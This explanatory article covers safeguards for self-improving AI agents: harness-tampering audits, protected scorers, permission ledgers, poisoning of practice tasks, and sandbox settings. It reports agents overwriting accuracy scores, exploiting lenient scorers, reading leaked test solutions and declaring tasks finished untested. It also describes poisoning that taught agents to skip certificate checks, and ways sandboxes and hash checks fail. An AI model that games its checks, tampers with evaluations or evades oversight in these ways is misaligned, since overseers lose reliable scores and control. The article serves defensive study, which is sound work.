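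Roesner and Kohno found the same flaw in the original DGM. They repaired both systems by removing the history from the agent's container, and the Hyperagents team confirmed the problem and the repair. The published Hyperagents results may still be right, because the older models in those experiments may never have looked in the history.

In a system that runs for years, replacing the model with a stronger one can expose an existing gap in the agent's restrictions, even if nobody changes the harness or the tests. A company that switches the office agent to a new model would therefore have to check again what the agent can read, as well as whether it still works.

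Telling the agent not to cheat is a weaker remedy. According to Shah and Kathrotia, explicit instructions reduce casual shortcuts, but agents in terminal environments have read leaked solutions and test files even when the prompt forbade it. They recommend removing the history and network access from the containers used for testing.

### How common tampering is

These cases could be rare accidents that researchers noticed because they were striking. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, tried to measure how often such edits occur. In their simplest example, a large and mostly harmless change contains two lines that overwrite the agent's accuracy with 1.0 before the harness saves it. Their definition of tampering is much wider, covering running, scoring, choosing and recording versions, and passing material on to later ones. An edit can count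 as tampering if it makes a measurement invalid, exceeds a permission, attributes a result to the wrong version, or leaves out something the process requires. They judge the code before and after the change, without considering what the agent intended.

To find a reliable auditor, Wang and colleagues had a model insert pairs of edits into real harness changes. The two edits in each pair had the same apparent purpose and location, but only one was tampering. GPT 5.6 Luna classified 89.6% of the edits correctly. When it had to locate the tampering itself, it found 74.9% of the planted cases, with a false-positive rate of 6.3%. The researchers then used GPT 5.6 Luna to audit the public records of five self-improving systems.

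Luna reported at least one case of tampering in 63.1% of the DGM's iterations and 73.6% of Hyperagents' iterations. The rates for the other systems ranged from 18.3% for AFlow, which searches for better workflows, to 84.6% for ADAS, which designs new agents.

These figures are one model's judgments, and false alarms could account for a good part of them. A harness change often contains many edits. If clean changes had ten edits each, and each edit had an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, Luna would report tampering in about 48% of them. The true rate of false alarms is probably lower, because the planted harmless edits were designed to resemble tampering and most real edits do not. The low figure for AFlow also suggests that Luna does not flag every change, though changes in that system may be smaller.

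Careless edits can spoil a record just as dishonest ones can, so even if every finding is correct, the DGM's agents did not necessarily cheat in 63.1% of iterations. Zhang and colleagues say they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in the agents, which is compatible with frequent tampering if tampering includes careless edits. They also say the scope of self-improvement includes evaluation harnesses as well as the agent's own code, so careless edits could affect scores.

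Wang and colleagues also found that tampering often persisted in the best agent's line of descent, so choosing high-scoring versions did not reliably remove such edits. This doesn't prove the edits caused the high scores, since a harmless flaw can survive alongside a real improvement.

### What the Infinity Machine puts out of reach

The Infinity Machine, the research agent from October 2026, separates what it can edit from what it can't more strictly than the DGM does. The editable part, called the genome, contains the prompts, tools, skills, lessons from earlier work, and the system's procedure for proposing changes to itself. The kernel contains the scorers, the private test data, the archive, the budget and the policy on permitted edits. *Infinity Machine* assigns anything the agent might legitimately want to change to the genome, and anything that would let it change its own grade to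 the kernel.

Before the kernel grades a proposed change, it checks three things:

- The change affects only files on permitted paths.
- Every file that belongs to the kernel is byte-identical to the original.
- The change affects at most 12 files.

Under the second condition, even correcting a spelling mistake in a comment would lead to rejection. This is crude, but it means the kernel does not have to determine whether an edit to a scorer is harmless, a judgment that a clever or confused agent might get wrong. The limit of 12 files does not itself protect the scorers, but it keeps each change small enough to examine.

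The private test data, like the scorers and credentials, stays out of the agents' sandboxes. An agent can see its score on the public data but not on the private data. The kernel records tool calls directly and reruns each solution in a separate sandbox, so a false log like the DGM's would not affect the grade.

This division can delay useful changes. The list of search strategies available to the agents was in the kernel, and several of the strategies were useless on hard problems. The developer replaced them by hand, and the next sessions on a problem in quantum information and on a small language model produced two of the system's better results. An agent that could edit the list might have fixed it sooner, but it might also have learned to favor strategies that exploited weak scorers.

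The kernel has also had little to block so far. Only one change that the system derived for itself reached the final check, which rejected it because of its cost. The developer saw no attempt to read private data or escape a sandbox, but did not search the logs systematically for such attempts.

### Permissions that pass from one version to the next

When image 42 replaces image 41, the company has to decide what the new version may do. Shah and Kathrotia propose that a modified harness may never grant itself broader access to files, the network or other processes than its parent had. If P(v) is the set of things that version v may do, each child must satisfy

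P(child) ⊆ P(parent)

If every version obeys this rule, no descendant can have more access than the first version. The office agent could write a tool for reading payroll files, but the tool would not work until a person gave the agent access to the files, even if the agent had a good reason to read them.

A written instruction to respect the limits would not be enough. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, one version of the agent was told not to declare a task finished if it had changed nothing or had not tested its change. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project, it stopped without proper checks in 6 cases, compared with 3 for the agent without that instruction. With so few tasks the increase may be chance, but the instruction did not prevent the behavior. In another version, code in the harness blocked the agent from finishing until it had passed the checks, and the number of such cases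 fell to zero.

Even an enforced limit on each child can fail when a parent has several. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each inherits the parent's limit, neither has more access than its parent, but together they can spend 200. The limit has to apply to all the live versions at once. If the parent had a budget B and had already spent s, the budgets of its children must satisfy

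b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B − s

Permissions can also combine in harmful ways. Suppose the office agent may read customer records and email suppliers, but may not email the records to suppliers. It produces two successors, one that can read the records and one that can email suppliers. Each passes its own check, but the first could give the records to the second, which could then email them to suppliers. Zhu and Wang therefore want permissions to describe complete actions, including what data the agent sends, to whom and for what purpose.

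One proposal is to keep a ledger outside the agents that records which versions are live and what each may still do. A separate program, the broker, checks the ledger before carrying out any protected action, such as a payment. When a new version takes over, the ledger retires the old one and activates the new one in a single step, so a crash cannot leave both versions able to spend.

The ledger also limits what a rollback restores. Suppose the company withdraws the office agent's access to payroll and then, after a faulty update, goes back to image 41, which still has the old access in its settings. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the restored program counts as a new version with a new entry in the ledger. It runs the old code but doesn't regain the withdrawn access or the money earlier versions spent. Shah and Kathrotia add that when permission rules become stricter, the scores of archived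 versions go out of date, because those versions earned them under looser rules. They recommend retesting old versions before anyone relies on them.

A candidate also may not approve itself. Zhu and Wang require evidence from parties that the candidate does not control, so separately named reviewers do not qualify if the candidate controls them. If the office agent starts three reviewing agents inside its own harness and all three approve its new router, the agent has in effect approved its own work.

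They prove that these protections hold if every protected action goes through the broker and the ledger's records are authentic. They also ran 32 prepared decisions through two test setups, and all 64 results matched the specification. The results show that the prototype follows its own rules, but not that it would withstand a determined agent. The prototype does not verify who is making a request, so a real deployment would have to add that.

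### Credentials that stop working after a change

The inheritance rule limits what a new version may do, but it doesn't set when somebody must review it again. Zhu and Wang point to a separate mechanism, capability-bound certificates, which can invalidate a credential when the record of an agent's model, tools and permissions changes. A company could detect such changes with a hash, a fingerprint that a program computes from a set of files. In practice any edit to the files changes the hash, so the credentials would stop working until somebody authorized the new configuration.

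When the company approves image 41 for the office agent, it could compute the fingerprint of the harness, prompts and tools, and issue an email key that works only with that fingerprint. If the agent then rewrote its email tool, the fingerprint would change and the mail service would refuse the key, without anyone having to notice the edit or judge whether it was dangerous. Something outside the agent would have to compute the fingerprint each time, because the agent could keep reporting the old one.

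It is hard to decide which files the fingerprint should cover. If it covers the agent's memory, every saved note will disable the key, and an employee who has to renew it several times a day will probably stop reading what changed. If it leaves the memory out, the customer service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds would keep its access, because only its memory had changed. A company could use stricter rules for more dangerous keys, so that a new note would suspend the right to issue refunds but not the right to read the calendar.

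### When the protected scorer is wrong

Keeping the scorer out of the agent's reach prevents the agent from rewriting it, but the scorer may still reward the wrong thing. Agents in the Infinity Machine exploited lenient scorers four times without editing any of them.

| Task | What the agents submitted | How the developer repaired the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest neural network that adds 10-digit numbers | A network with four of its weights moved into the program as constants, so that it seemed to have one parameter | Counted such constants as parameters |
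| Find a larger quantum error-correcting code | A near miss, which the formula for partial credit ranked above a confirmed code | Gave partial credit only to much closer misses |
| Find planets in telescope data, first scorer | Single dips in starlight of 500% to 1,200%, and about 90 pairs of stars that eclipse each other | Added physical limits and tests for faults in the data |
| Find planets in telescope data, second scorer | 240 events seen only once and 39 seen twice, which earned unlimited credit | Required at least three events |

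A planet cannot block more than 100% of a star's light, so a person would have immediately dismissed the 500% dips. The scorer accepted them because nobody had thought to rule them out. Two of the scorers stayed exploitable for a full iteration before the developer repaired them. In the first 14 research campaigns, 39 runs scored higher than the solutions they started from, and in 8 of those the gain came wholly or partly from a scorer that later needed repair.

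The agents were fairly open about some of this. After shrinking the adding network, they mentioned the loophole when asked what a reviewer might object to. In the second planet search, an agent wrote in its notebook that the extra credit was in events without a cap. *Infinity Machine* recommends reading the notebooks as a low-effort way to detect such exploits, though this works only while agents write down what they are doing.

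The most instructive failure was a mistake, not an exploit. In the system's autonomous mode, an agent chooses the research problem and writes the scorer, which goes into the kernel after a series of checks. In one run, the agent chose to look for a better sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 31 numbers in order. Fewer comparisons are better, and the record was 180. The agent meant to score a network with n comparisons as (186 − n)/11, but it entered the two ends of the range in the wrong order. The kernel therefore calculated (n − 175)/11, which gave higher scores to networks with more comparisons.

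As a result, an ordinary network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the record scored 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored 0.364, and the system would have treated it as a step backward and left it out of the final report. The kernel had confirmed that the scorer gave the right values for known networks. A second agent had tried to trick the scorer with 23 invalid solutions, and the scorer rejected them all. Neither check tested whether better networks received higher scores. The search never found a network with 179 comparisons, so the error did no harm this time.

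The developer had made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task but noticed it before any agent started work. The proposed remedy is to include known solutions of different quality among the checks and confirm that the better ones score higher.

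## Whether checks before release catch a harmful version

A gate can pass a harmful version even if nobody has tampered with the tests and the scorer has no errors, because any set of tests covers only part of what the agent will do. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a far stricter standard. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with axioms describing its hardware, its environment and its goal, and searches for a proof that

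E[U | switch now] > E[U | keep searching]

Here U is how well the machine achieves its goal over its remaining lifetime, and E is the expected value. The machine compares accepting an improvement now with searching further, so it will not accept a small improvement that would rule out a bigger one.

Nobody can write such axioms for the office agent, because they would have to describe the employees, the chat service, and a model with billions of weights whose response to a changed prompt nobody can derive without running it. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so they built the Darwin Gödel Machine to test its changes instead. The proofs that exist for current agents, such as Exo's proof that its history survives every edit, cover the code around the model and don't show that a new version will do its job well.

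### What a passed test establishes

Exo's default guardian checks only that a candidate builds. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee that the candidate works correctly or is an improvement. Running the candidate provides more evidence, but a faulty version can still pass. Suppose a new router misdirects one reply in a hundred, at random. The chance that it handles n test messages without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, so it passes a 20-message test about 82% of the time. The company would need 299 messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. These figures assume that the test messages resemble real ones and that the test checks who received each reply.

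A candidate can also pass because the tests never run its new code. If the repaired router has a branch for two messages that arrive in the same second, and the tests send one message at a time, the router will pass whether or not the branch works. Shah and Kathrotia recommend confirming that the changed code actually ran, ideally on the failures that prompted the change. They warn against automatically deleting code that did not run, since some of it may handle rare emergencies, and suggest triggering those emergencies on purpose.

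Repeated testing creates a different problem, because a system that keeps whatever scores best on the same tasks gradually adapts to them. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which unrestricted self-improvement produced the highest score on the development tasks but almost no gain on unfamiliar ones, and more than doubled token use. In another case, the search produced programs that looked up the answers to the visible tests and failed completely on hidden ones.

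### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained how a program can pass on a flaw that is nowhere in its source code. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run, and programmers use the existing version of a compiler to build the next one. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it inserted a secret way in. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both additions again. Someone could then remove the additions from the compiler's source code, and the old compiler would still put them into the new version, where a reviewer who read all the source code would not find them.

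A coding agent that writes its own successor resembles Thompson's compiler, since the running version produces the next one. The comparison is loose because the compiler reinserted its flaw every time, while an agent may or may not repeat a flaw, depending on its model and instructions.

### Agents that learned to skip a security check

Roesner and Kohno tested whether an outsider could give an agent such a habit without access to its code or its model. The outsider controls only the practice tasks that the agent uses to measure and improve itself, for example by publishing a set that a developer later adopts. In the main experiment, the agents had to write programs that fetch web pages. Such a program normally checks a website's certificate to make sure that an attacker isn't impersonating the site. The researchers designed the practice tasks so that only programs that skipped this check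 could pass.

They tried this on the DGM, its successor Hyperagents, and SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent), a 2025 research system that revises the instructions for its own coder. After 4 to 12 rounds of self-improvement, depending on the system, each agent attempted each of ten ordinary tasks three times. The websites in these tasks had valid certificates, so a safe program would have worked just as well.

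| Agent | Model | Solutions that skipped the check after poisoned practice | After clean practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, in both runs | 0 of 30, in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30, in one run | Not tested |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30, in both runs | 0 of 30, in both runs |
| DGM, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, in both runs | 0 of 30, in both runs |
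| DGM, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30, in both runs | 0 of 30, in both runs |
| DGM, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30, in both runs | Not tested |

The habit also appeared in work that had little to do with fetching pages. On five larger tasks, such as installing a package, the affected agents skipped the check in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions, while the agents they started from never skipped it.

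The DGM was affected only after the researchers changed its prompt, which a real outsider could not have done. The original prompt asks for general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials the DGM never wrote a tool that could contain the fault. Its developers added that instruction to prevent overspecialization, so any protection it gave was accidental. In one run with gpt-oss-120b, the DGM wrote a faulty tool but never used it. A company that later switched to a model that uses its tools more often might have triggered the fault without changing any code.

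The difference between 30 and 0 is too large to be chance for these particular agents, but each row of the table comes from only one or two self-improvement runs. The researchers first tried the attack with five kinds of fault, and it failed in early trials for most of them. A later attempt with a different security check affected between 15 and 43 of 48 solutions. The practice sets contained only poisoned tasks, so it is unknown whether a few such tasks in a large ordinary set would have the same effect.

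Tests of whether a program works would not have detected the fault, because a program that skips the check fetches the same page as one that doesn't if the website is genuine. The affected versions scored perfectly on the poisoned tasks, so a gate based on those tasks would have favored them. However, Roesner and Kohno point out that an ordinary security scanner could easily have found the problem in the programs these versions wrote. They expect outsiders to respond with subtler faults, but note that these were also harder to pass on.

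### Reviewers that shared the agent's goal

SICA already had three reviewers, each a language model with a different prompt, that examined every proposed change before SICA adopted it. In the runs with Qwen, all three endorsed skipping the check in every case. They raised objections about the change's complexity and testing, but not about the loss of security.

In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the part of SICA that proposes changes flagged the instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it to certain conditions. The reviewers asked only for simpler guidance, and the faulty instruction remained in the final version.

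Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose job was to veto any proposal that raised a security problem. In the first round, the reviewer approved the change, reasoning that the check would be skipped only in test environments and that a strict version would fail the tests. Half of the ordinary tasks then received unsafe solutions. In the second round, the reviewer insisted on trying a secure connection first, and all the solutions were safe. This was one experiment with one model, but it suggests that pressure for a high score can affect even a reviewer that is supposed to ignore the score. They propose an enforced veto that does not depend on the score.

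A model reviewer may do better if it gathers its own evidence. In the Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, one agent writes a research task and another looks for faults in it. The first run's task was to find a large code, a set of binary words that stay distinguishable after each loses two digits. The agent that wrote the task said the largest known code had 215 words. The auditing agent searched public leaderboards, downloaded a code with 223 words, and verified it with its own program. Without this audit, the system could have presented an already public code as a discovery.

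The audit of the sorting-network task did not identify its reversed score. The auditing agent described the score as rising when the network used fewer comparisons. The agent that wrote the task had intended this, but the kernel calculated the opposite. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that the auditor's score for the record was 0.545 and the kernel's was 0.4545, but did not find out why they differed.

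### Trying to remove the habit

If a harmful version has already passed, more practice may not repair it. Roesner and Kohno let one affected version of each agent keep improving itself on four different sets of tasks. The table gives the number of solutions, out of 30, that still skipped the check afterward.

| Further practice | DGM, altered prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
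| Clean tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tasks | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks that penalized the fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean practice had almost no effect because skipping the check did not lower the agent's score. One of the general security tasks covered certificates, but nothing in it indicated that a secure connection was involved. The agents often passed it without using the faulty tool or instruction.

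Only tasks designed around this fault made a clear difference, and even they did not always remove it. The DGM wrote a second, safe tool but kept the old one and still used it in 8 solutions. SICA limited its instruction to tasks that call for an exception, and Hyperagents deleted its instruction. A company could write such tasks only if it already knew what was wrong.

An archive allows a simpler repair, at least in principle. If the company knows when the agent first used the poisoned tasks, it can restore a version from before then and discard all later ones. It would lose their improvements, but it would not have to find every place where the fault might remain.

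### What the Infinity Machine's gate allows

The Infinity Machine has one of the more explicit gates. Once a candidate has passed the kernel's check that it changed only permitted files, the kernel runs it on two groups of tasks. The first contains a file parser, a route-planning problem and a graph-coloring problem. The second, held back from the agent that proposes changes, contains two others, on merging intervals and packing bins. The kernel accepts the candidate under these conditions:

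- Its score does not fall by more than 0.03 on either group.
- It costs no more than 1.5 times as much as the current version.

If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the candidate for a person to review. This is sensible because the system's agents have repeatedly exploited weak scorers, and a large gain may be another exploit. The agent proposing a change must also predict which failures the change will fix. The kernel checks these predictions against the results and relies less on an agent whose predictions keep turning out wrong.

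The gate has tested one change that the system derived for itself, a set of four notes for its playbook. They included advice to avoid repeating searches from earlier runs and to run a one-minute pilot before a long computation. The score on the first group rose from 0.927 to 0.944, and the score on the second stayed at 1.000. But the agent ran more experiments, which raised the cost from $2.72 to $5.50, or 2.02 times as much, so the gate rejected the notes. *Infinity Machine* describes the gain as within the noise because the kernel ran each task only once.

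These scores also show that the rule requiring a person's attention for large gains could not have applied. If scores run from 0 to 1, a version at 0.927 can gain at most 0.073, which is below the rule's threshold. The rule would need harder tasks or a lower threshold to have any effect.

The five tasks also don't measure harm, because none of them requires a secure connection or a decision about customer data. An agent that had learned to skip certificate checks would probably score as well as before and pass. Roesner and Kohno suggest that a self-modifying system keep its own tasks to test properties it must not lose, such as security, and use them alongside any outside tasks it adopts.

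### How small losses add up

The allowance of 0.03 prevents the gate from rejecting good candidates because of random variation, but it creates a risk of drift. Suppose each new version scores 0.029 lower than the one before. Every loss is within the allowance, yet after ten versions the total is

10 × 0.029 = 0.29

A system that started at 0.927 would then be at 0.637, although each version had passed. Cost can grow even faster under its limit. If each of ten versions cost 1.5 times as much as the last, the tenth would cost about 58 times as much as the original (1.5¹⁰), though a separate cap on spending per run would stop the growth at some point.

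This can happen only if the gate compares each candidate with the version it would replace. *Infinity Machine* describes that comparison and mentions no fixed baseline. It also lists a minimum gain of 0 among its settings but doesn't explain what the setting applies to. If the setting means that the overall score may never fall, the gate would reject all ten versions in the example. Even then, one group of tasks could decline while the other improved, and a worse version could pass by luck. If random variation had a standard deviation of 0.03, a version that was really 0.029 worse would appear to be at least as good about one time in six.

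Shah and Kathrotia define their gate against the starting harness, which prevents drift below the starting point. With an allowance of 0.03, the second loss in the example would bring the total to 0.058, and the gate would reject it. But a system that had improved by 0.2 could then lose nearly all of that gain, one version at a time, without triggering the gate. To prevent this, it could compare each candidate with the best score so far:

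accept if s′ ≥ max(s₀, s₁, …, sₜ) − 0.03

Here s′ is the candidate's score, s₀ is the starting version's, and sₜ is the current version's. This rule also has a weakness, because one lucky result can set a standard that no later version meets. Rerunning the best earlier version alongside each candidate would reduce the problem, but it would require more testing.

### Old scores under new rules

Comparing a version with an earlier one makes sense only if both were tested under the same rules. Suppose image 41 scored 0.90 when the office agent could email customers without asking. The company then requires approval for each email, and image 43 scores 0.86 because some tasks run out of time while waiting for a person. A gate that compares the recorded scores would reject image 43, even though image 41 might score only 0.84 under the new rule.

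An archive can make this worse if the system favors high-scoring parents, as the DGM does. Such a system would keep building on image 41 because of a score it earned under the old, looser rules. Its descendants might inherit behavior that suited those rules, such as sending an email before checking it.

In the Infinity Machine's search for planets, the same list of claimed discoveries dropped from 94.5 points to 30.5 on the public data, and from 77.5 to 21.75 on the hidden data, after the developer closed loopholes in the scorer. Of the 104 runs the developer classified, only two scored worse than their starting solution, and both were in this search, under a stricter scorer. These changes were to scoring rather than permissions, but they would make a comparison misleading in the same way.

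Changes to permissions take more work to correct for than changes to the scoring formula. If only the formula changes, a system can recalculate old scores from saved results, as the Infinity Machine now does when somebody corrects a score range. But if the agent is no longer allowed to do something it did in the old test, the saved results don't show what it would have done instead, so the company has to run the old version again.

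### What a person can see in a large change

Human review might catch harms that the tests don't measure, depending on what the reviewer looks at. The faulty tool that the DGM wrote with Qwen turned off certificate checking in plain code, and a programmer who knew the subject would probably have noticed. One of SICA's instructions was harder to judge. It told the coder to skip the check for a kind of certificate that test servers often use. Skipping it there can be legitimate, but in every solution the coder also skipped it for ordinary websites. A reviewer who read only the instruction could reasonably have approved it.

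A reviewer of an agent's changes therefore needs to see samples of the agent's work as well as the changed text. For the office agent, these might be 20 unlabeled replies to ordinary customers, some written by the old version and some by the new. This review would still miss rare faults, for the same reason that a test of 20 messages does.

Harmful code is also harder to find in a larger change. In the example from Wang and colleagues, the two lines that overwrite an accuracy score are easy to find in a ten-line change but easy to miss in one of two thousand lines. The Infinity Machine's limit of 12 files helps, though a single file can be very long. Splitting a large change into smaller ones makes each easier to read, but the harm may come from their combined effect.

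The developer of the Infinity Machine found serious errors through his own checks. After the automatic scorer had accepted a set of possible planets, he checked them manually and found pairs of stars and other false signals among them. On the chip-design task, he read the logs and found several faults in the measuring program, including one that counted design errors at the wrong stage. But a separate reviewing agent also caught a 1,000-day error in the first report on a planet candidate. This is one person's account of his own project, and nobody counted the errors that both he and the agents missed.

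There is less evidence on human supervision of self-improving agents. Roesner and Kohno cite a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues in which limited supervision substantially reduced the loss of safety, but the supervision was simulated. Simulated supervisors don't get tired or rush approvals to clear a backlog, as human reviewers might. This is a real concern because companies such as Anthropic already describe human review as a bottleneck.

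## How the separation is enforced, and where it has failed

Even if a harmful version gets past every test and reviewer, it can damage only what it can reach. Before an agent works on its own code, its builders therefore decide which files, networks, credentials and programs each part of the system may use, and have the operating system or another outside program enforce those limits. For the office agent, the simplest arrangement is for a second copy to edit the source code in a separate workspace while the running instance keeps answering employees.

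Governments have begun to give advice on this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on May 1. The guidance covers agents in general, but much of it applies to an agent that edits its own harness.

### Keeping the work away from the live installation

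A separate container gives the second copy its own files and processes, so the running instance keeps working even if that copy runs a command that deletes a folder or stops every program it can find. Containers on one machine share a kernel, the central part of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start. MOSS's coding tool runs directly on the host, without a container or a virtual machine.

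Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a lighter barrier for Claude Code. Once a user turns it on, the operating system confines the agent's shell commands and every program they start. By default, they can write only to the folder where the agent is working. This protects a live installation only if it is outside that folder, since otherwise the agent could still edit its own running code. The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, so a team that wants one barrier around everything has to put the whole agent inside it.

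The workspace may need some files from outside, such as shared test data. A read-only mount lets programs in the container read a folder but not change it, so the agent cannot damage files that other programs depend on. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running OpenClaw and other agents in a sandbox, makes the system folders read-only. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* warns that an agent able to write to those folders could replace ordinary programs with altered ones. A read-only mount does not keep files secret, because the agent can still copy whatever it can read.

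The agent's settings and permission files belong outside the area it can write to, because an agent that can edit them could grant itself more access. Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from changing its settings files. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex normally lets an agent write to the project folder but keeps a few folders inside it read-only, including the ones that hold Codex's own settings and the project's Git history. Protecting the Git history means a bad edit can't also destroy the earlier version.

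### Cutting off networks and credentials

An agent with open internet access can send company data to a stranger or download a library that nobody has checked, so Codex keeps the network off by default. During setup, the cloud version can go online to install the dependencies the user has listed, and it has access to any secrets the user has supplied. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

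Claude Code's sandbox sends traffic through a proxy, a program that passes on network requests, and asks the user to approve each new site. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so the agent's commands cannot change its rules. It checks each site's name but not the content of encrypted traffic, and Anthropic warns that approving a broad site such as GitHub can leave a way to send data out. OpenAI describes a similar policy for its own use of Codex, which allows expected sites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

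The workspace should also have no credentials for live services. If the agent mistakes the real customer database for a test copy and tries to delete data, the command will fail. The agent's requests to the company that runs its model do need a key. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* explains that a program outside the sandbox holds this key and adds it to each outgoing request, so the agent can use the model but cannot copy the key.

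If a key has to be inside the agent's environment, its permissions and lifetime can be limited. OpenAI tells developers who host an agent's environment themselves to give the environment a key that can connect it and do nothing else, while the application uses a separate key with broader rights. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job ends, so a leaked key soon becomes useless.

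A sandbox that restricts where commands can write may still leave secrets exposed. By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read the files where developers commonly keep their cloud and server keys. They also inherit any credentials in environment variables, the named values that one program passes to another. The user has to block access to both.

### Separating the author from the release

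OpenAI recommends treating Codex's work like any other pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before it joins the main code. To enforce this, the repository has to reject direct changes from the agent's account. The build and the release run under other accounts, so the agent cannot approve its own change or release something different from what the reviewer read. The supervisor also has to check that the image it starts is the one the pipeline tested. NVIDIA identifies NemoClaw's sandbox image by a fingerprint of its contents, because somebody could later attach a name such as "latest" to a different image.

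The supervisor needs its own account because programs that share an account can usually stop one another. For this reason, NVIDIA runs OpenClaw's gateway under a different account from the agent's commands. It warns that an agent sharing the gateway's account could stop the gateway and restart it with altered settings. A supervisor with its own account can also stop a hung agent. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency includes such a shutdown control in its standard for government agencies.

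Backups also have to be out of the agent's reach, or whatever deletes the data may delete them too. A separate account can copy the user state every night to storage where neither the agent nor the supervisor has permission to delete anything.

Logs need similar protection, because a team that has lost them may never learn what went wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want agents to have no write access to logs, and want any request to delete logs to require a person's approval. In their hypothetical example, someone asks an agent that installs security updates on a company's computers to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

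### Permissions for a small team

Suppose two programmers look after the office agent. They could divide the permissions as follows.

| Part | May read | May write | May start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's workspace | A copy of the source code and invented test conversations | That copy, and proposed changes in the repository | Tests inside its own container |
| Build pipeline | Approved source code and the list of dependencies | New images and test results | Test containers without user state |
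| Supervisor | Released images, health checks and requests for changes | Its own log, and a snapshot of the user state before each switch | The workspace, and the running instance from a released image |
| Running instance | User state and its own settings | User state and requests for changes | Sandboxed commands for office work |

None of the four may write to the backups, the permission rules or the supervisor's program. Those belong to the programmers, who access them with a login they don't use for everyday work.

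If the message router sends an employee somebody else's answer and the employee complains, the running instance writes a change request. The request describes the fault but leaves out the conversations, which may contain private data or hidden instructions. The supervisor starts a fresh workspace, where the second copy of the agent edits the router, runs the tests and proposes the change. If this copy accidentally deletes everything it can write to, the team loses an hour of work and starts another workspace.

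A programmer reads the proposal, paying particular attention to edits to the tests or build instructions. After she approves it, the pipeline fetches the code from the repository, not the workspace, so a stray library the agent installed while working can't end up in the release.

Building image 42 runs code that the agent wrote, since an edit to the build instructions takes effect during the build. The build container therefore has neither user state nor the key that marks an image as released. A later step, which runs none of the agent's code, adds the mark once the tests have passed. The supervisor then checks the mark and the fingerprint, takes a snapshot of the user state, stops image 41 and starts image 42. It goes back to image 41 if the new instance fails its health checks.

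The supervisor is the most powerful part of this system, so it should be a short program with no model in it. The programmers' accounts are another weak point. If a programmer runs the agent on her laptop under her own login, the repository treats the agent's actions as hers, and the agent can approve its own proposal.

### NemoClaw's locked settings

Products often include many of these protections, but finding out which ones are enabled takes some care. NVIDIA's question-and-answer page *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) lists an "immutable, hash-verified" settings folder among the controls that an agent in NemoClaw cannot modify. It adds that even an agent influenced by prompt injection cannot relax its own policy. The page cites only NVIDIA's guide to security practices.

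In that guide, by contrast, the settings folder is writable by default so that the agent can manage its settings and install skills. NVIDIA acknowledges that an agent could use this access to weaken the gateway's protections or send its model requests to an attacker's server.

The hash check has the same limitation. NemoClaw's image includes a hash of the main settings file, but by default the account that runs the agent owns both the file and the hash, so the agent could change the settings and replace the hash to match. NVIDIA says the hash is not tamper-proof in this default setup, and NemoClaw starts even if the hash does not match the file.

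The claim becomes accurate for the main settings file once the operator locks the folder from the host. The lock transfers ownership of the file and its hash to the administrator's account and makes both read-only. NemoClaw then will not start if the file does not match its hash. NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls* describes a further check that stores hashes of the locked files on the host, which can reveal a change even if someone with administrator rights rewrote a file and then restored its permissions. Installations locked before NVIDIA added this check do not have these host-side hashes.

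NVIDIA recommends the lock for assistants that run continuously and handle sensitive work, and considers the writable folder appropriate for development. A self-modifying office agent fits both descriptions. The lock also covers the folders for skills, plugins and memory, so it would stop the agent from changing its settings or learning through text. With two copies, the team could lock the running instance and leave the workspace writable, but the running instance would have to propose each new skill as a change.

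NVIDIA's other claims are more plausible. For example, it says that a program outside the sandbox enforces the network rules. But all of these claims are the company's own descriptions of its product, and it reports no independent test of them.

### Limits that disappear quietly

A restriction can also be configured but not enforced. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, because a required package is missing, for example, the program shows a warning and runs commands outside the sandbox. An administrator can make the program refuse to start instead. NemoClaw uses a Linux feature called Landlock to enforce file restrictions, but silently skips those restrictions on kernels too old to support Landlock. The separate account for the gateway also stops working if the container starts without administrator rights.

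The same settings can therefore protect one server and leave another unprotected. The two programmers could test the settings each time a workspace starts by having a small script inside it try to open a website, read a key file and write to the settings folder. All three attempts should fail. OpenAI supplies a command that runs any other command under Codex's sandbox, which makes such tests easy.

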